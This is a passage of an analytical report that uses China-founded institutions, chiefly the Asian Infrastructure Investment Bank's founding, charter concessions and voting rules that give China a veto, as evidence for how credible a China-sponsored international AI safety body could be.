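# What China-founded international institutions suggest for a global AI safety body

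## Why does China found international institutions, and what would make one credible?

Since 2001 China has founded or co-founded several international organisations, including two development banks, a security grouping in Eurasia and, in July 2026, an organisation for cooperation on artificial intelligence (AI). Western governments distrusted most of them at first. When President Xi Jinping proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) in 2013, the Obama administration urged other countries to stay out, as the political scientist Tamar Gutner recounts in American University's *If US Attempts World Bank Retreat, AIIB Could Step In*. Every other major country that pays into such banks without borrowing from them joined anyway, except Japan.

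How China-founded institutions have behaved is evidence of whether other governments could trust an AI safety body sponsored by China. An AI safety body here means an international organisation that would assess, monitor or set rules for the risks of advanced AI. Its sponsor is the state that proposes it and usually hosts it and pays the largest share of its costs. The evidence is indirect because a bank gives its members loans, which they want, while a body that assessed AI risk would issue findings that some members would not welcome. But the founders of either must decide who may join and how the members make decisions.

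### Four institutions

The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) is a multilateral development bank, which means that states own it and that it borrows on capital markets and lends for development. The AIIB (2026) reports 111 approved members and capital of $100 billion. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa founded the New Development Bank (NDB), a smaller bank of the same type, which reached ten members when it admitted Uzbekistan in June 2026. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO) also has ten members, which Fergana's *SCO Leaders Sign 28 Agreements at Bishkek Anniversary Summit* lists as Belarus, China, India, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan.

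The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is still being set up. Its main work will be capacity building, which means training, technology and funding that help states develop and use AI themselves. Twenty-nine states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Three must ratify it before it takes effect, according to the international lawyer Konstantinos Magliveras (2026). China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, the first approval by any of the founding members, of which EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) counts 38.

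| | AIIB | NDB | SCO | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | Opened 2016 | Opened 2015 | Founded 2001 | Agreement signed 2026 |
| Seat | Beijing | Shanghai | Beijing | Shanghai |
| Members | 111 | 10 | 10 | 38 founding states |
| Main function | Loans for infrastructure | Loans for infrastructure and sustainable development | Security and political cooperation | AI capacity building and policy coordination |
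| Decision rule | Votes differ with capital; China holds 26.4% | Votes follow shares; the five founders hold equal shares | Consensus | Consensus, with a two-thirds vote if that fails |
| Western members | 20 of the 27 EU states, the UK, Canada, Australia and others; not the US | None | None | None among the first 37 |

The AIIB stands out among the four organisations because five of the G7, the group of large advanced democracies, are members. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a briefing for European standards bodies, lists 37 WAICO members, none of them G7 or EU states. India is also missing from that list, although it belongs to the other three organisations.

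### How voting rules turn into control

Suppose five states own a bank. State A has paid in 30 units of capital, B 25, C 20, D 15 and E 10. Under weighted voting, members have different numbers of votes, usually based on the capital they contribute, so A has 30 of the 100 votes and E has 10. If a loan needs a simple majority, A and B can approve it with their combined 55 votes, but A can neither approve nor block it alone.

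Now suppose the charter requires a supermajority, a share well above half, for the largest decisions, and sets it at 75 votes. The four states other than A have only 70 votes between them, so A alone holds a blocking minority (the smallest set of votes that can stop a decision). This gives A a veto in practice, even if the charter never mentions one. B, with 25 votes, just misses having a veto, because the other states have exactly 75. If A gave six of its votes to E, no state would have a veto. A small change in vote share can therefore matter a great deal near the threshold, but hardly at all elsewhere.

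If each of the five states instead has one vote and decisions need a two-thirds majority, four must agree, so any two states can block a decision but no single state can. Under consensus, a decision passes without a vote if no member objects, so E has the same power to block it as A despite having paid in a third as much. Some charters, including WAICO's, allow a vote when consensus fails, so a lone objector can delay a decision but not block it.

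### A small voice in the existing bodies

China's share of world output rose from 3.6% in 2000 to 17.7% in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026), a briefing for US legislators. Its voting share at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank lagged far behind. The IMF lends to countries in financial crisis, and a member's votes there depend mostly on its quota, the capital it commits.

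In December 2010 the IMF's governors approved a package of reforms. According to the IMF's *Historic Quota and Governance Reforms Become Effective* (2016), it would double total quotas to about $659 billion and move more than 6% of quota shares towards emerging economies and other under-represented members. China's voting share would rise from 3.8% to about 6%. But the package could not take effect until three-fifths of the members, holding 85% of the votes, accepted a linked amendment to the fund's charter. The United States held 16.7% of the votes, so the other members, with 83.3%, could not meet the threshold without it. The US government could not accept the amendment until Congress authorised it.

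The U.S. Congress did not ratify the IMF reform amendment until 18 December 2015. The People's Bank of China's *The PBC Welcomes the Ratification by the U.S. Congress* was polite but mentioned a "protracted delay". The amendment came into force on 26 January 2016, the same month the AIIB opened.

The US government had pushed for the IMF reform, partly to keep China content, and stood to lose very little because its voting share would fall to 16.5%, which was enough to keep its veto. Republicans in Congress still worried about losing influence, according to the Horn Observer's *IMF reforms clear last hurdle with US adoption*. In April 2015, while the reform was still stalled, Brookings' *Lessons for the AIIB from the experience of the World Bank* pointed out the irony that China was offering more money to institutions whose leading shareholder could not agree to take it.

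The blocked IMF reform explains some of the AIIB, but probably not the idea itself. Jing Qian, a political scientist who studies development banks, recalls in the U.S.-China Nexus Podcast's *The State of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank* (2024) that a Chinese think tank floated the bank in 2009, a year before the reform was on paper. Besides representation, Qian gives two motives, a large shortage of infrastructure finance and a loss of faith in the American-led economic system after the crash of 2008. China had also argued for years that the World Bank should do more for infrastructure and growth, and borrowers complained that it was slow. The blocked reform gave China a grievance that other emerging economies shared, which must have made recruiting members easier.

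Critics suspected less public-spirited motives. The Obama administration feared that China would use the bank's lending to gain influence in the region without applying strong environmental and social standards. This is a serious worry that only the bank's later conduct can answer. The AIIB would lend too little to absorb China's surplus steel and cement, which was another suspected motive. The Brookings commentary estimated that a very successful AIIB might lend $20 billion a year after five years, while China's steel industry alone needed $60 billion a year of extra demand.

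A lack of votes explains China's motives less well outside finance. No global AI organisation had given China too few votes, because none with real powers existed. Magliveras notes that the UN's discussions of AI cannot produce binding rules, which leaves room for the founder of a new body to write the first draft. SESEC believes China wanted to shape an alternative architecture instead of accepting existing rules. Smaller states have their own reasons to support such bodies. In *As It Turns 25, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization Reflects the New World*, Umarov (2026) expects bodies like the SCO to keep helping smaller powers adapt as friction between the great powers grows.

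### Contested multilateralism, and who counts as the rival

Morse and Keohane (2014) define "contested multilateralism" by three conditions. There must be an established institution with a mission and rules. A dissatisfied coalition must shift its activity to a different institution, whether old or new. And the challenger's rules must conflict with the incumbent's or significantly modify them.

The process begins when the coalition fails to change the incumbent from inside. The status quo survives if the coalition has no alternative, but if it has one, the incumbent would normally adapt to keep its authority. Morse and Keohane see two reasons it might not. The incumbent may not believe the threat to leave, or someone with a veto may block the change. In the IMF case, Congress closely fits the second description.

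A coalition can then move the issue to an existing body that suits it better (regime shifting) or build a new one (competitive regime creation). In the 1980s, the United States and other rich countries wanted stronger patent protection but could not get it at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), where each country had one vote and developing countries wanted weaker standards. So they took the issue to the world trade talks. The resulting TRIPS agreement of 1994 bound every member of the new World Trade Organization to minimum standards and let members enforce them through its dispute system. Morse and Keohane's examples of competitive regime creation include the International Renewable Energy Agency and the Proliferation Security Initiative, a US-led effort to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction.

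The AIIB is an example of the creation route, but a mild one. Its founders modelled its charter on the Asian Development Bank's, its environmental and social standards resemble those of its peers, and it has co-financed 56 projects with the World Bank and 67 with the Asian Development Bank. Its clearest change was to who holds the votes. WAICO also fits the concept awkwardly, because there is so little established global AI regulation for it to contradict.

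Several of Morse and Keohane's leading examples are Western projects, so it is hard to treat the tactic as peculiarly Chinese, and Beijing does not. In *More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (2026), China's State Council Information Office accuses unnamed countries of forming "exclusive groups and blocs" and of obstructing reform at the IMF and the World Bank to protect their own dominance. The office wants to improve the present system rather than replace it, and warns against "reinventing the wheel". It presents the International Organization for Mediation, which China launched in Hong Kong in 2025, as a complement to existing courts and arbitration bodies. A Western diplomat might call the same organisation a competitor. Whether a body counts as a "rival" depends on the viewer, so the label is a poor guide to whether the body deserves trust.

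### Three tests of credibility

In this report, an institution is credible if states other than its sponsor join and stay, outsiders rely on what it produces, and it sometimes acts against its sponsor's interest. Outsiders can observe all three, but any one alone can mislead.

Membership is the easiest measure of credibility to count, but perhaps also the easiest to obtain with money. India is the AIIB's largest borrower, with more than $10 billion by 2024 according to Qian, and Turkey came second, with more than 20 projects. Either could want the loans while doubting the bank's independence. European membership is somewhat better evidence because those countries mostly pay in without borrowing, though they too may have joined for contracts or goodwill in Beijing. Remaining a member doesn't necessarily show confidence in the bank either. Canada suspended its participation indefinitely after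 a Canadian employee alleged in 2023 that the Chinese Communist Party dominated the bank, yet the AIIB's member list of January 2026 still includes Canada.

Outsiders' reliance on an institution is better evidence of its credibility, provided that they had a choice. All three major credit-rating agencies give the AIIB their top grade, and investors use those grades when they buy its bonds, but the agencies are judging whether the bank will repay, not whether it is impartial. Outsiders may also rely on an institution because they have no alternative. WIPO regained some of its standing in patent diplomacy partly because the trade talks had stalled and rich countries no longer had another workable option. Most WAICO members have limited AI capabilities, so they might take its training and advice whatever they thought of the sponsor.

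Action against the sponsor's interest is the hardest evidence of an institution's independence to fake. But a sponsor may accept losing on small matters, and a powerful one can keep unwelcome proposals from reaching a vote, so a record without clashes proves little. It is fairer to compare a new institution with existing ones than with a standard of perfect independence. The Congressional Research Service cites several studies suggesting that US allies tend to get better terms from the IMF and the development banks than other countries do.

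Morse and Keohane describe a case that shows what a convincing result looks like, though it involves powerful members rather than a single sponsor. After the attacks of September 2001, the UN Security Council made states freeze the assets of people it listed as linked to al-Qaeda, who had little chance of appeal. France and Britain, both permanent members of the Council, had endorsed the policy. In 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down the EU regulation that applied it to Yassin Kadi, a Saudi national, because the regulation denied him a proper defence. The Council responded in 2009 by creating an ombudsperson to review requests for removal from the list. At that time its sanctions committee needed consensus to remove a name, so one state could keep a person on the list. In 2011 the Council changed the rule so that the committee needed consensus to reject the ombudsperson's recommendation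 to remove someone. By 2013, 26 people had come off the list through the ombudsperson and three requests had failed.

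## How did the AIIB win Western members, and what did China concede?

When Britain applied to join the AIIB on 12 March 2015, 27 governments were already in the talks and the deadline for becoming a founder was less than three weeks away. When the bank opened ten months later, China had a smaller share than its finance minister had once expected, and the charter committed the bank to open procurement and to environmental and social policies. Some of these changes began before any large Western country applied, so the Western members were not responsible for all of them.

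### Asia first

Xi proposed the bank in Jakarta in October 2013, and Chinese ministers spent the next year recruiting neighbours. *The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank* (Callaghan and Hubbard, 2016), a working paper from the Australian National University, traces the talks from a first consultation with more than ten Asian governments in January 2014. China left India out of that round and reportedly invited it soon after Narendra Modi became prime minister. On 24 October 2014, 21 Asian states signed a memorandum of understanding in Beijing. Vietnam and the Philippines signed despite their disputes with China over the South China Sea.

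According to Xinhua's *AIIB authorized capital amounts $100 billion* (2014), the memorandum's signatories agreed that the bank would have its headquarters in Beijing and that members' shares would depend mainly on the size of their economies. The board would be non-resident, at least at first, so directors would meet periodically instead of working at headquarters full time. China secured the headquarters before any Western government had joined, although Indonesia had lobbied for Jakarta and an early planning document, described by the development news site Devex, had left the choice of city open.

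### The American campaign

US officials lobbied their Australian counterparts not to sign the memorandum. President Obama and Japan's prime minister, Shinzo Abe, raised concerns with the Australian prime minister, Tony Abbott. China reportedly offered Australia "a senior role" if it signed early. Callaghan and Hubbard, drawing on press reports, say the cabinet was divided, with the treasurer in favour of joining and Abbott and the foreign minister against. Australia did not sign, and South Korea also held back. One Australian newspaper reported that South Korea was looking to Australia for guidance.

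The US campaign asked allies to give up membership but offered them little in return. The United States could have pressed for better standards from inside the bank, but Congress was still blocking the IMF reform and was very unlikely to pay for a seat in a Chinese-led institution. US officials also framed their objections mainly as concerns about standards, which gave allies little reason to stay out if they got good answers to those concerns. Several countries friendly to the United States had already signed up. In March 2015, Yun Sun, a China specialist at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, listed Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Singapore, Thailand, the Philippines, New Zealand and Pakistan among them.

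New Zealand had become the first Western member that January, but Britain's application mattered far more because Britain belonged to the G7. In *UK announces plans to join Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank* (2015), the chancellor, George Osborne, stressed opportunities for British companies, and the government promised to help the bank adopt the best standards of accountability and transparency. Callaghan and Hubbard point to another motive, Britain's wish to attract Chinese finance to London rather than Frankfurt. Sun adds that the government wanted to repair relations with China, which had suffered after the Dalai Lama's visit to London in 2012 and British statements about Hong Kong in 2014.

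Britain told its G7 partners that it would apply shortly before it did so, and an American official complained anonymously about Britain's "constant accommodation" of China. Five days later France, Germany and Italy announced that they would join, although the US secretary of state had appealed personally to Germany. Luxembourg and Switzerland followed the same week, and smaller European states rushed to apply before the 31 March deadline. Australia and South Korea also applied. The Korean government worried that European founders would have more say in an Asian bank than Korea did.

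The bank then had 57 prospective founders. Their negotiators adopted its charter, the Articles of Agreement, in Singapore on 22 May 2015, and 50 states signed it in Beijing on 29 June. The other seven had until the end of the year to sign (AIIB, 2015). Canada missed the founding round and joined later. The United States and Japan stayed out, although US officials stopped discouraging others from joining and began proposing joint projects with the World Bank. Japan's government said it still needed to know how the bank would be run.

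### The bank before and after

In a July 2015 article, now on the Stimson Center's site, Sun argued that Western entry had changed the bank and called the Europeans' decision to join "the pivotal event". Once inside, the new members could bargain together over the charter, and China adapted its plans to keep them. Sun also gave some credit to American and Japanese suspicion, which made China more careful.

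| | Before Britain applied | Under the Articles of Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| China's share of capital | Up to 50% | About 30% |
| Chinese veto | No agreed voting rule | China can block the largest decisions |
| Members from outside Asia | China invited them in 2014, then put them off in early March 2015 | 20 of the 57 founders, with about a quarter of the capital |
| Procurement | General praise for other banks' standards | Suppliers from any country can compete |
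| Environmental and social standards | A promise of "high-standard and feasible" policies | Every project must comply with the bank's policies |
| Board | Non-resident | Non-resident |

China's most visible concession was a smaller share of the bank's capital. In mid-2014 the finance minister, Lou Jiwei, expected China to hold about half, according to Reuters' *China says welcomes US, Japan to join in new infrastructure bank*. But in July, Xinhua's *Chinese share in proposed Asian bank 'flexible'* (2014) quoted him as saying that the share did not have to reach 50% and could fall if many countries took part. In October he said that China would not seek a majority.

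Most of the later fall in China's share came from dilution as more countries joined. In Callaghan and Hubbard's figures for the final allocation, China has 30% of the shares and members from outside Asia have 25%. If China had bought the same number of shares and nobody from outside Asia had joined, it would have held 30 of the remaining 75, or 40%. Russia, South Korea and Australia, which count as Asian members and also joined that spring, took another 15%. Without them either, China would have held 30 of 60, the half that Lou had expected.

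The newcomers diluted China's share, but mostly through a formula that the Asian signatories had accepted months earlier. China may also have bargained, since it reportedly offered in early 2015 to reduce its share to attract the Americans and Europeans. The smaller share did not save China money, because 30% of $100 billion is $30 billion, while half of the $50 billion that members first expected to subscribe would have been $25 billion.

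In late March 2015 the Wall Street Journal reported that China had offered European governments a bank in which it would have no veto (the Bretton Woods Committee reproduced the article). Chinese and European officials told the newspaper that this offer had been critical in winning over Britain, France, Germany and Italy. AFP's *China denies seeking veto power in new bank* (2015) quotes China's vice finance minister, Shi Yaobin, as responding that it was "an unfounded proposition that China seeks or foregoes veto power". Shi added that every member's share would shrink as others joined. Yonhap, the South Korean news agency, treated a similar answer from China's foreign ministry as an implicit admission.

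Three months later, the Articles left out the most important concession the press had reported. They still gave China a veto, because it held 26% of the votes and the largest decisions needed 75%. The Center for Global Development's *I Just Read the AIIB's Articles of Agreement* (2015) called China's veto powers stronger than expected. Caixin Global's *China Said to Likely Enjoy Veto Power over AIIB's Big Decisions* (2015) offers a possible explanation. It quotes a source close to the bank as saying that China would have gone below a quarter of the votes if countries such as Japan and the United States had wanted to join. If that is right, the two governments most worried about Chinese control helped to preserve it by staying out. But the account rests on one anonymous source, and nobody tested the offer.

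Sun's best evidence concerns members from outside Asia. On 6 March 2015 Lou told reporters that applications from outside the region were "not considered for now". Britain applied six days later and China welcomed it. Lou's remark was out of line with what Chinese officials had been saying for almost a year, so this was less of a reversal than it looks. In April 2014 Premier Li Keqiang offered to consult countries "in and outside Asia" (China Daily, 2014). That summer Lou said that China was in contact with the United States, Japan and European countries and would welcome them. In early 2015 Zhou Qiangwu, a finance ministry official, wrote that any country could become a founder by signing the memorandum before the end of March.

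Lou had attributed the delay to a "relative consensus" among the 27 existing members, so the reluctance may have come from Asian governments that did not want to share their influence. When Britain applied, Sun observed that if the members really had agreed to make outsiders wait, and China changed the policy within days, the episode was better evidence of China's hold on the negotiations than of European influence.

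Western pressure probably mattered more for procurement. US critics had China's bilateral lending in mind. *U.S. Allies Split with Washington, Bank with China* (Snell, 2015), a brief for a commission that advises Congress, quotes a Brookings finding that 70% of Chinese-financed infrastructure and other contracts in Africa went to approved, mostly state-owned, Chinese companies. Article 13 of the AIIB's charter forbids the bank to restrict purchases to suppliers from any particular country (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Articles of Agreement of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank*, 2015). Australia had made open procurement one of its five conditions for joining. Sun also noticed that Chinese officials gradually stopped talking about the bank as an outlet for surplus industrial capacity. Lou had praised other banks' procurement standards in October 2014, but that was much weaker than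 a binding article.

China promised environmental and social standards early but filled in the details later. Xinhua's *AIIB to set up high-standard, feasible safeguard policies* (2014), published on the day of the memorandum, reports Lou's statement that the bank would draw on the practices of existing lenders. The Articles require every project to comply with the bank's own policies but leave the content of those policies to the directors. AIIB's *Report on the Articles of Agreement of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank* (2015), which the negotiators wrote as a guide to interpreting the Articles, adds that the policies should follow international best practice. AIIB (2015) records that the negotiators discussed a draft of the environmental and social framework in Singapore in May, where all 57 governments had representatives. European officials therefore had a chance to influence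 the framework, which matters more in practice than the short clause in the Articles.

China kept the board non-resident, although US officials had pushed for resident directors, who could check management day to day. Jin Liqun, who led the preparations and became the bank's first president, still defends that choice. In an interview, *The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank's first president defends China's role* (Gordon, 2025), he argued that managers have no real responsibility if the board approves each project for them. If the European members asked for a resident board, they didn't get one, but they may not have minded much, since the European Investment Bank has had a non-resident board since 1957.

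### The bank China may have wanted anyway

The rival explanation is that China needed a conventional development bank for its own reasons and was building one before the Europeans joined. Early hiring supports this. Jin, who took charge of the working group in February 2014, had been a vice-president of the Asian Development Bank and an alternate director for China on the World Bank's board. Natalie Lichtenstein, an American who had been a World Bank lawyer for 30 years, became chief counsel for setting up the AIIB in 2014, according to OpenUM's *Nathalie Lichthenstein*, a conference biography. Gutner's *AIIB* credits her with drafting the charter and Stephen Lintner, another American veteran of the World Bank, with leading the design of the environmental and social framework. Gutner doesn't date Lintner's appointment, so we can't tell whether it came before the Europeans joined.

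*Governance of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in Comparative Context* (Lichtenstein 2018) explains that the founders copied an existing model partly to start faster and to give an untried institution more credibility. Investors and rating agencies could also assess the bank more easily if it resembled others they knew. This matters because a top credit rating lets a development bank borrow cheaply and pass the saving on to its borrowers. Callaghan and Hubbard thought it would embarrass China if the AIIB lacked the AAA rating its peers had.

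China also needed a bank it could control completely less than critics supposed, because it already had two large state lenders, the China Development Bank and the China Eximbank, and it set up a $40 billion Silk Road Fund in late 2014. Any of them could finance a project without asking foreign directors, but none could make Chinese money acceptable to a neighbour that distrusted China. Callaghan and Hubbard give the example of a railway from China to India, which would have to cross Myanmar, where large Chinese-funded projects had already caused resentment. A loan from a bank with many owners might get the line built where a loan from China would not. On this view, outside scrutiny was one of the benefits China sought from the bank.

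The two explanations are hard to separate, however. Members pay in only a fifth of the AIIB's capital, or $20 billion. The other $80 billion is a promise to pay if the bank cannot meet its debts, and a bondholder would value that promise more from Germany than from most of the countries that borrow from the bank. The need for a good credit rating was therefore a reason to want European members. Hiring a World Bank lawyer in 2014 could have served both purposes, by producing a sound charter and by showing doubtful governments that they could expect one.

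### What the dates can and cannot show

In 2014, before Britain applied, China hired Lichtenstein and made its early promises on safeguards, and Lou said that China would not seek a majority. Britain's application therefore cannot have caused any of these. The timing also suggests that the Europeans had less influence on the charter than it might seem. France, Germany and Italy took part in only the last two of the five negotiating meetings, and Britain in the last three. They had less than two months between the application deadline and the final text.

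But the order of events reveals little about motive. China may have made its early promises because it hoped to attract Western governments, or because US criticism had shown which promises it would need to make. *The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in a Fracturing Multilateral System* (Zhu, 2026) treats the smaller voting share, the pledges on standards and the World Bank recruits as reassurance in response to Western alarm. The dates also don't show what happened in the last few meetings. Successive drafts of the charter would show whether a European delegation had tightened a particular clause, and ministers' statements and press leaks are much weaker evidence.

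Sun's argument is more convincing if China made concessions because it wanted Western members, rather than because they had joined. China had already made much of its eventual concessions by the time they applied, and it kept the headquarters, the non-resident board and a veto. The American campaign failed to keep allies out, but it may have improved the bank, because it meant China had to offer them good standards to get them to join.

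### Why it paid to be early

Lichtenstein said at the University of Oxford (2018) that the bank had grown from the 26 countries negotiating in January 2015 by "leaving the door open". Countries that joined before the deadline got better terms. A French source told AFP that France preferred to help draw up the treaty rather than "looking on from outside the process".

Founders helped write the bank's rules, which favoured them. Each received 600 extra votes, as many as it would get by buying $60 million of shares. The extra votes are trivial for Germany but useful to Iceland or Malta. Each founder also has the right to name a director or an alternate, permanently or in rotation with others in its group. A state that joins later does so on terms the bank sets, and existing members decide how many shares it may buy.

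Late Western applicants also have little room to buy shares, because the charter reserves at least 75% of the capital for Asian members unless a supermajority agrees otherwise, and the founders from outside Asia took nearly all of the remaining quarter. The negotiators left only a few shares unallocated for later members.

Australia gained some influence without committing itself. It applied in March 2015, published its five conditions and took part in the April and May meetings. The government confirmed that it would become a founder only on 24 June, when the final text was available and the signing was five days away (Australian Treasury, *Australia to join the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank*, 2015). Callaghan and Hubbard think that Australia and South Korea might have had more influence if they had helped to draft the charter from the start, though their hesitation may have given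 them slightly more leverage over governance. China could have opened the bank without either country.

The United States gave up influence by staying out of the AIIB when its charter was written. If it applied now, it would need the approval of members holding a majority of the votes. To change the charter after joining, it would also need China's consent, because amendments take three-quarters of the votes and China holds more than a quarter.

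## How much control do the AIIB's voting rules give China?

China can block the AIIB's largest decisions on its own, but it needs other members' votes to pass even a small one. It has 26.4% of the votes, according to S&P Global Ratings' credit report *Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank* (2026). That is just over the quarter needed to block a decision that requires a supermajority, and about half of what China would need to approve a loan.

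### From shares to votes

Each share in the bank carries one vote, and each founding member gets 600 more. The charter also reserves 12% of all votes as "basic votes", which it divides equally among all members.

The charter originally allocated 981,514 shares to the 57 founders, including 297,804 to China. Each founder also gets 600 founder votes, or 34,200 in all, which brings the subtotal to 1,015,714 votes. Basic votes must be 12% of the final total, so this subtotal is the other 88%, and the final total is about 1,154,220. About 138,506 of those are basic votes, or 2,430 for each member.

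| | Share votes | Founder votes | Basic votes | Total | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 297,804 | 600 | 2,430 | 300,834 | 26.06% |
| Other 56 founders | 683,710 | 33,600 | 136,076 | 853,386 | 73.94% |
| All founders | 981,514 | 34,200 | 138,506 | 1,154,220 | 100% |

Forum Macao, which links China with Portuguese-speaking countries, reported the same 26.06% vote share for China when governments signed the charter. Even if all the other founders had voted together, they would have been about one percentage point short of three-quarters of the vote.

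China had 30.34% of the shares, and the extra votes put its voting power about four percentage points below that. AIIB's *Financing Infrastructure for Tomorrow* (2025), a corporate brochure, presents the formula as a benefit to smaller shareholders. The smallest do benefit: the Cook Islands own five shares, about 0.0005% of the total, and have about 0.11% of the votes. But these gains are spread across a hundred countries, and China still has more than the 25% of votes needed to block decisions that require a supermajority.

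Admitting more countries hardly changes China's voting power. Basic votes are always 12% of the total and are split equally among members, so a newcomer takes only a few from each existing member. Most newcomers have also bought very few shares. The bank has grown to 106 full members, yet China's share of the votes is slightly larger than it was at the start.

Late payment explains part of the increase. AIIB's *Condensed Financial Statements (Unaudited)* (2026) list 976,322 shares at the end of June, and the formula gives China 26.1% of the votes based on that total. However, a 2019 AIIB filing for US investors says members cannot vote with shares on which payments are overdue. Members were behind on $204 million of capital in June, or about 10,200 shares. Excluding those shares raises China's portion to 26.4%, the figure in the credit report.

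The other members would need new capital to dilute China's veto away. Even if they bought all the remaining shares of the one million the charter authorises, China would still have about 25.6% of the votes on the founding membership, and 25.5% with all 111 approved members. A capital increase of only about 2%, or $2.1 billion, would bring China below 25% if it bought none of the new shares. Hong Kong is a separate member with about 0.8% of the votes, and bringing their combined share below 25% would take an increase of about 5%.

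But a capital increase needs three-quarters of the votes, so China would have to agree to it. Members also have a first claim on new shares, called pre-emptive rights, and Lichtenstein notes that only a unanimous vote can change these rights. China would therefore have to approve the increase and then decline to buy its portion.

### What China can block, and what it can lose

The bank has two boards. Each member appoints a governor, usually a minister, and the governors meet once a year to decide the most important questions. Between these meetings, twelve directors, each representing one or more members, supervise the bank's work.

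| Votes needed | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Two-thirds of the governors, with 75% of all votes | Raising the bank's capital or one member's shareholding; electing or removing the president; suspending a member; changing the size of the board of directors or making it resident; amending the charter |
| 75% of all votes, on the board of directors | Major operational and financial policies; delegating decisions to the president |
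| A majority of the governors, with a majority of all votes | Admitting members; new types of financing; setting up subsidiaries |
| A majority of the votes cast | Most other decisions, including individual loans, the strategy and the budget |

China's veto covers every decision in the first two rows. China can prevent its own suspension, for example, and keep the board non-resident no matter how many other members want a change. It can also block changes to the environmental and social standards that Western governments cared about when they joined. The directors used the three-quarters rule in December 2025, when they approved a revised policy on complaints from people affected by projects (AIIB's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025)).

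A veto only preserves existing arrangements, however, and other members have one too if they act together. The bank's Western members are 20 EU states, Britain, Norway, Switzerland, Iceland, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. On the June 2026 shareholdings, they have about 27% of the votes. China could not weaken the bank's standards if they all opposed it, and it needed the support of at least one of them to install the present president. But China can use its veto alone, while the Western members need 27 governments to agree. If Germany, Australia, France, Britain or Italy voted differently, the rest would have less than a quarter of the votes, too few for a veto.

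Small states also have some protection, because a supermajority requires two-thirds of the governors as well as three-quarters of the votes. With 106 members, any 36 can block a decision that needs a supermajority, even if they hold almost none of the bank's shares.

China cannot veto an ordinary loan. S&P Global Ratings put India at 7.5% of the votes, Russia at 5.9%, Germany at 4.1% and South Korea at 3.5%. If all four sided with China, the five would have 47.4%, still short of a majority. A majority could also overrule China on what the charter means, since the directors interpret it and members can appeal only to the governors.

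In practice the directors rarely take a formal vote. Instead, the chairman judges the sense of the meeting, and a director who disagrees can ask for a vote or have an objection recorded. Lichtenstein says voting power still counts in the chairman's judgement. An objection from a director with a quarter of the votes must therefore weigh more than one from a director with 4%, even where neither could block the decision.

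### The American veto at the World Bank

The United States has a similar veto at the World Bank with a much smaller share of the votes. Its share in the bank's main lending arm fell from 35% in 1947 to just above 15% in 2018. That is still enough to block changes to the charter, which need the support of three-fifths of the members with 85% of the votes. Members raised the vote threshold from 80% to 85% in 1989, as part of an agreement that let the American share fall below 20% without ending the veto.

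The AIIB's 75% threshold is normal for a development bank, but it is unusual for one member to have more than a quarter of the votes. The Inter-American Development Bank is another case. Its charter gives the United States 30% of the shares, and almost all votes there are proportional to shares. The United States can therefore block any decision that needs three-quarters of the votes, much as China can at the AIIB.

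China's veto at the AIIB covers more decisions than the American veto at the World Bank, most importantly the choice of president. The World Bank's directors choose its president by a simple majority, so the United States could be outvoted, but every president has been American. A simple majority is also enough at the Asian Development Bank, where every president has been Japanese. The largest shareholders have kept these posts through convention and bargaining, which suggests that China might keep the AIIB's presidency even without a veto. The studies cited by the Congressional Research Service, on favourable treatment for American allies, also concern influence that no charter grants.

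### A board that meets four times a year

If informal influence matters that much, so does day-to-day oversight of the AIIB's managers. The World Bank's directors work at its headquarters and sometimes meet twice a week. The AIIB's non-resident directors meet only four times a year, according to Devex's *What's new with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank*.

The argument over resident directors is older than the AIIB. When governments designed the World Bank and the IMF in 1944, John Maynard Keynes, who led the British delegation, wanted directors who kept their jobs at home and came only when there was something to decide. He thought full-time directors would cost too much and have too little to do. The Americans wanted resident directors and won. According to Lichtenstein, the United States pressed for a resident board again at the founding of the European Bank for Reconstruction and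 Development, reportedly because it wanted strong influence over daily business.

That history suggests a large shareholder gives something up when it accepts a non-resident board. China probably loses less from the arrangement than Germany or India does, even though its director is also absent between meetings. The bank is in Beijing, close to the Chinese ministries that deal with it, and both its presidents have been former Chinese officials. Urgewald, a German group that campaigns on development finance, believes the dispersed board makes the bank less accountable. But when S&P first rated the bank in 2017, it did not think the arrangement weakened oversight "in any meaningful way".

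In 2018 the directors also let the president approve projects that set no precedent, raise no serious policy questions and carry no unusual financial risk. *Independent Review of the Delegated Project Approval Process* (De Silva, 2024), commissioned by the bank's own evaluation unit, counted 36 such approvals by the end of 2023. They were worth $4.8 billion and made up 14% of all the projects the bank had approved. In 2023 alone the president approved 38% of projects, because the directors had complained about their workload and widened the delegation that April.

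The wider delegation was limited mainly to projects in which another development bank takes the lead and the AIIB contributes no more than $500 million. The other bank does much of the checking on those projects, which makes them a poor way for China to fund its favourites. The directors also have two weeks to look at each project and can call it in to decide on it themselves. They had called in at least six, including three loans to the Philippines and one to Indonesia worth $1.6 billion in total. When discussing the projects they called in, directors raised labour standards, support for natural gas and whether the AIIB's money was adding anything.

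De Silva compared 20 projects and found no systematic difference in quality between those the president approved and those the board approved. This is reassuring about preparation and compliance with the bank's policies, but the review did not examine whether political preferences affected which projects were put forward. The Centre for Financial Accountability, an Indian advocacy group, objected that the public could not tell in advance which projects would go to the president, so people with concerns did not know whom to warn.

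The review expressed more concern about the future. Directors may not have time to read each project in two weeks if the number of projects grows, and new senior managers might care less about quality. De Silva suggested that the board review an occasional project at random, so that managers could not predict which ones it would examine.

### From Jin Liqun to Zou Jiayi

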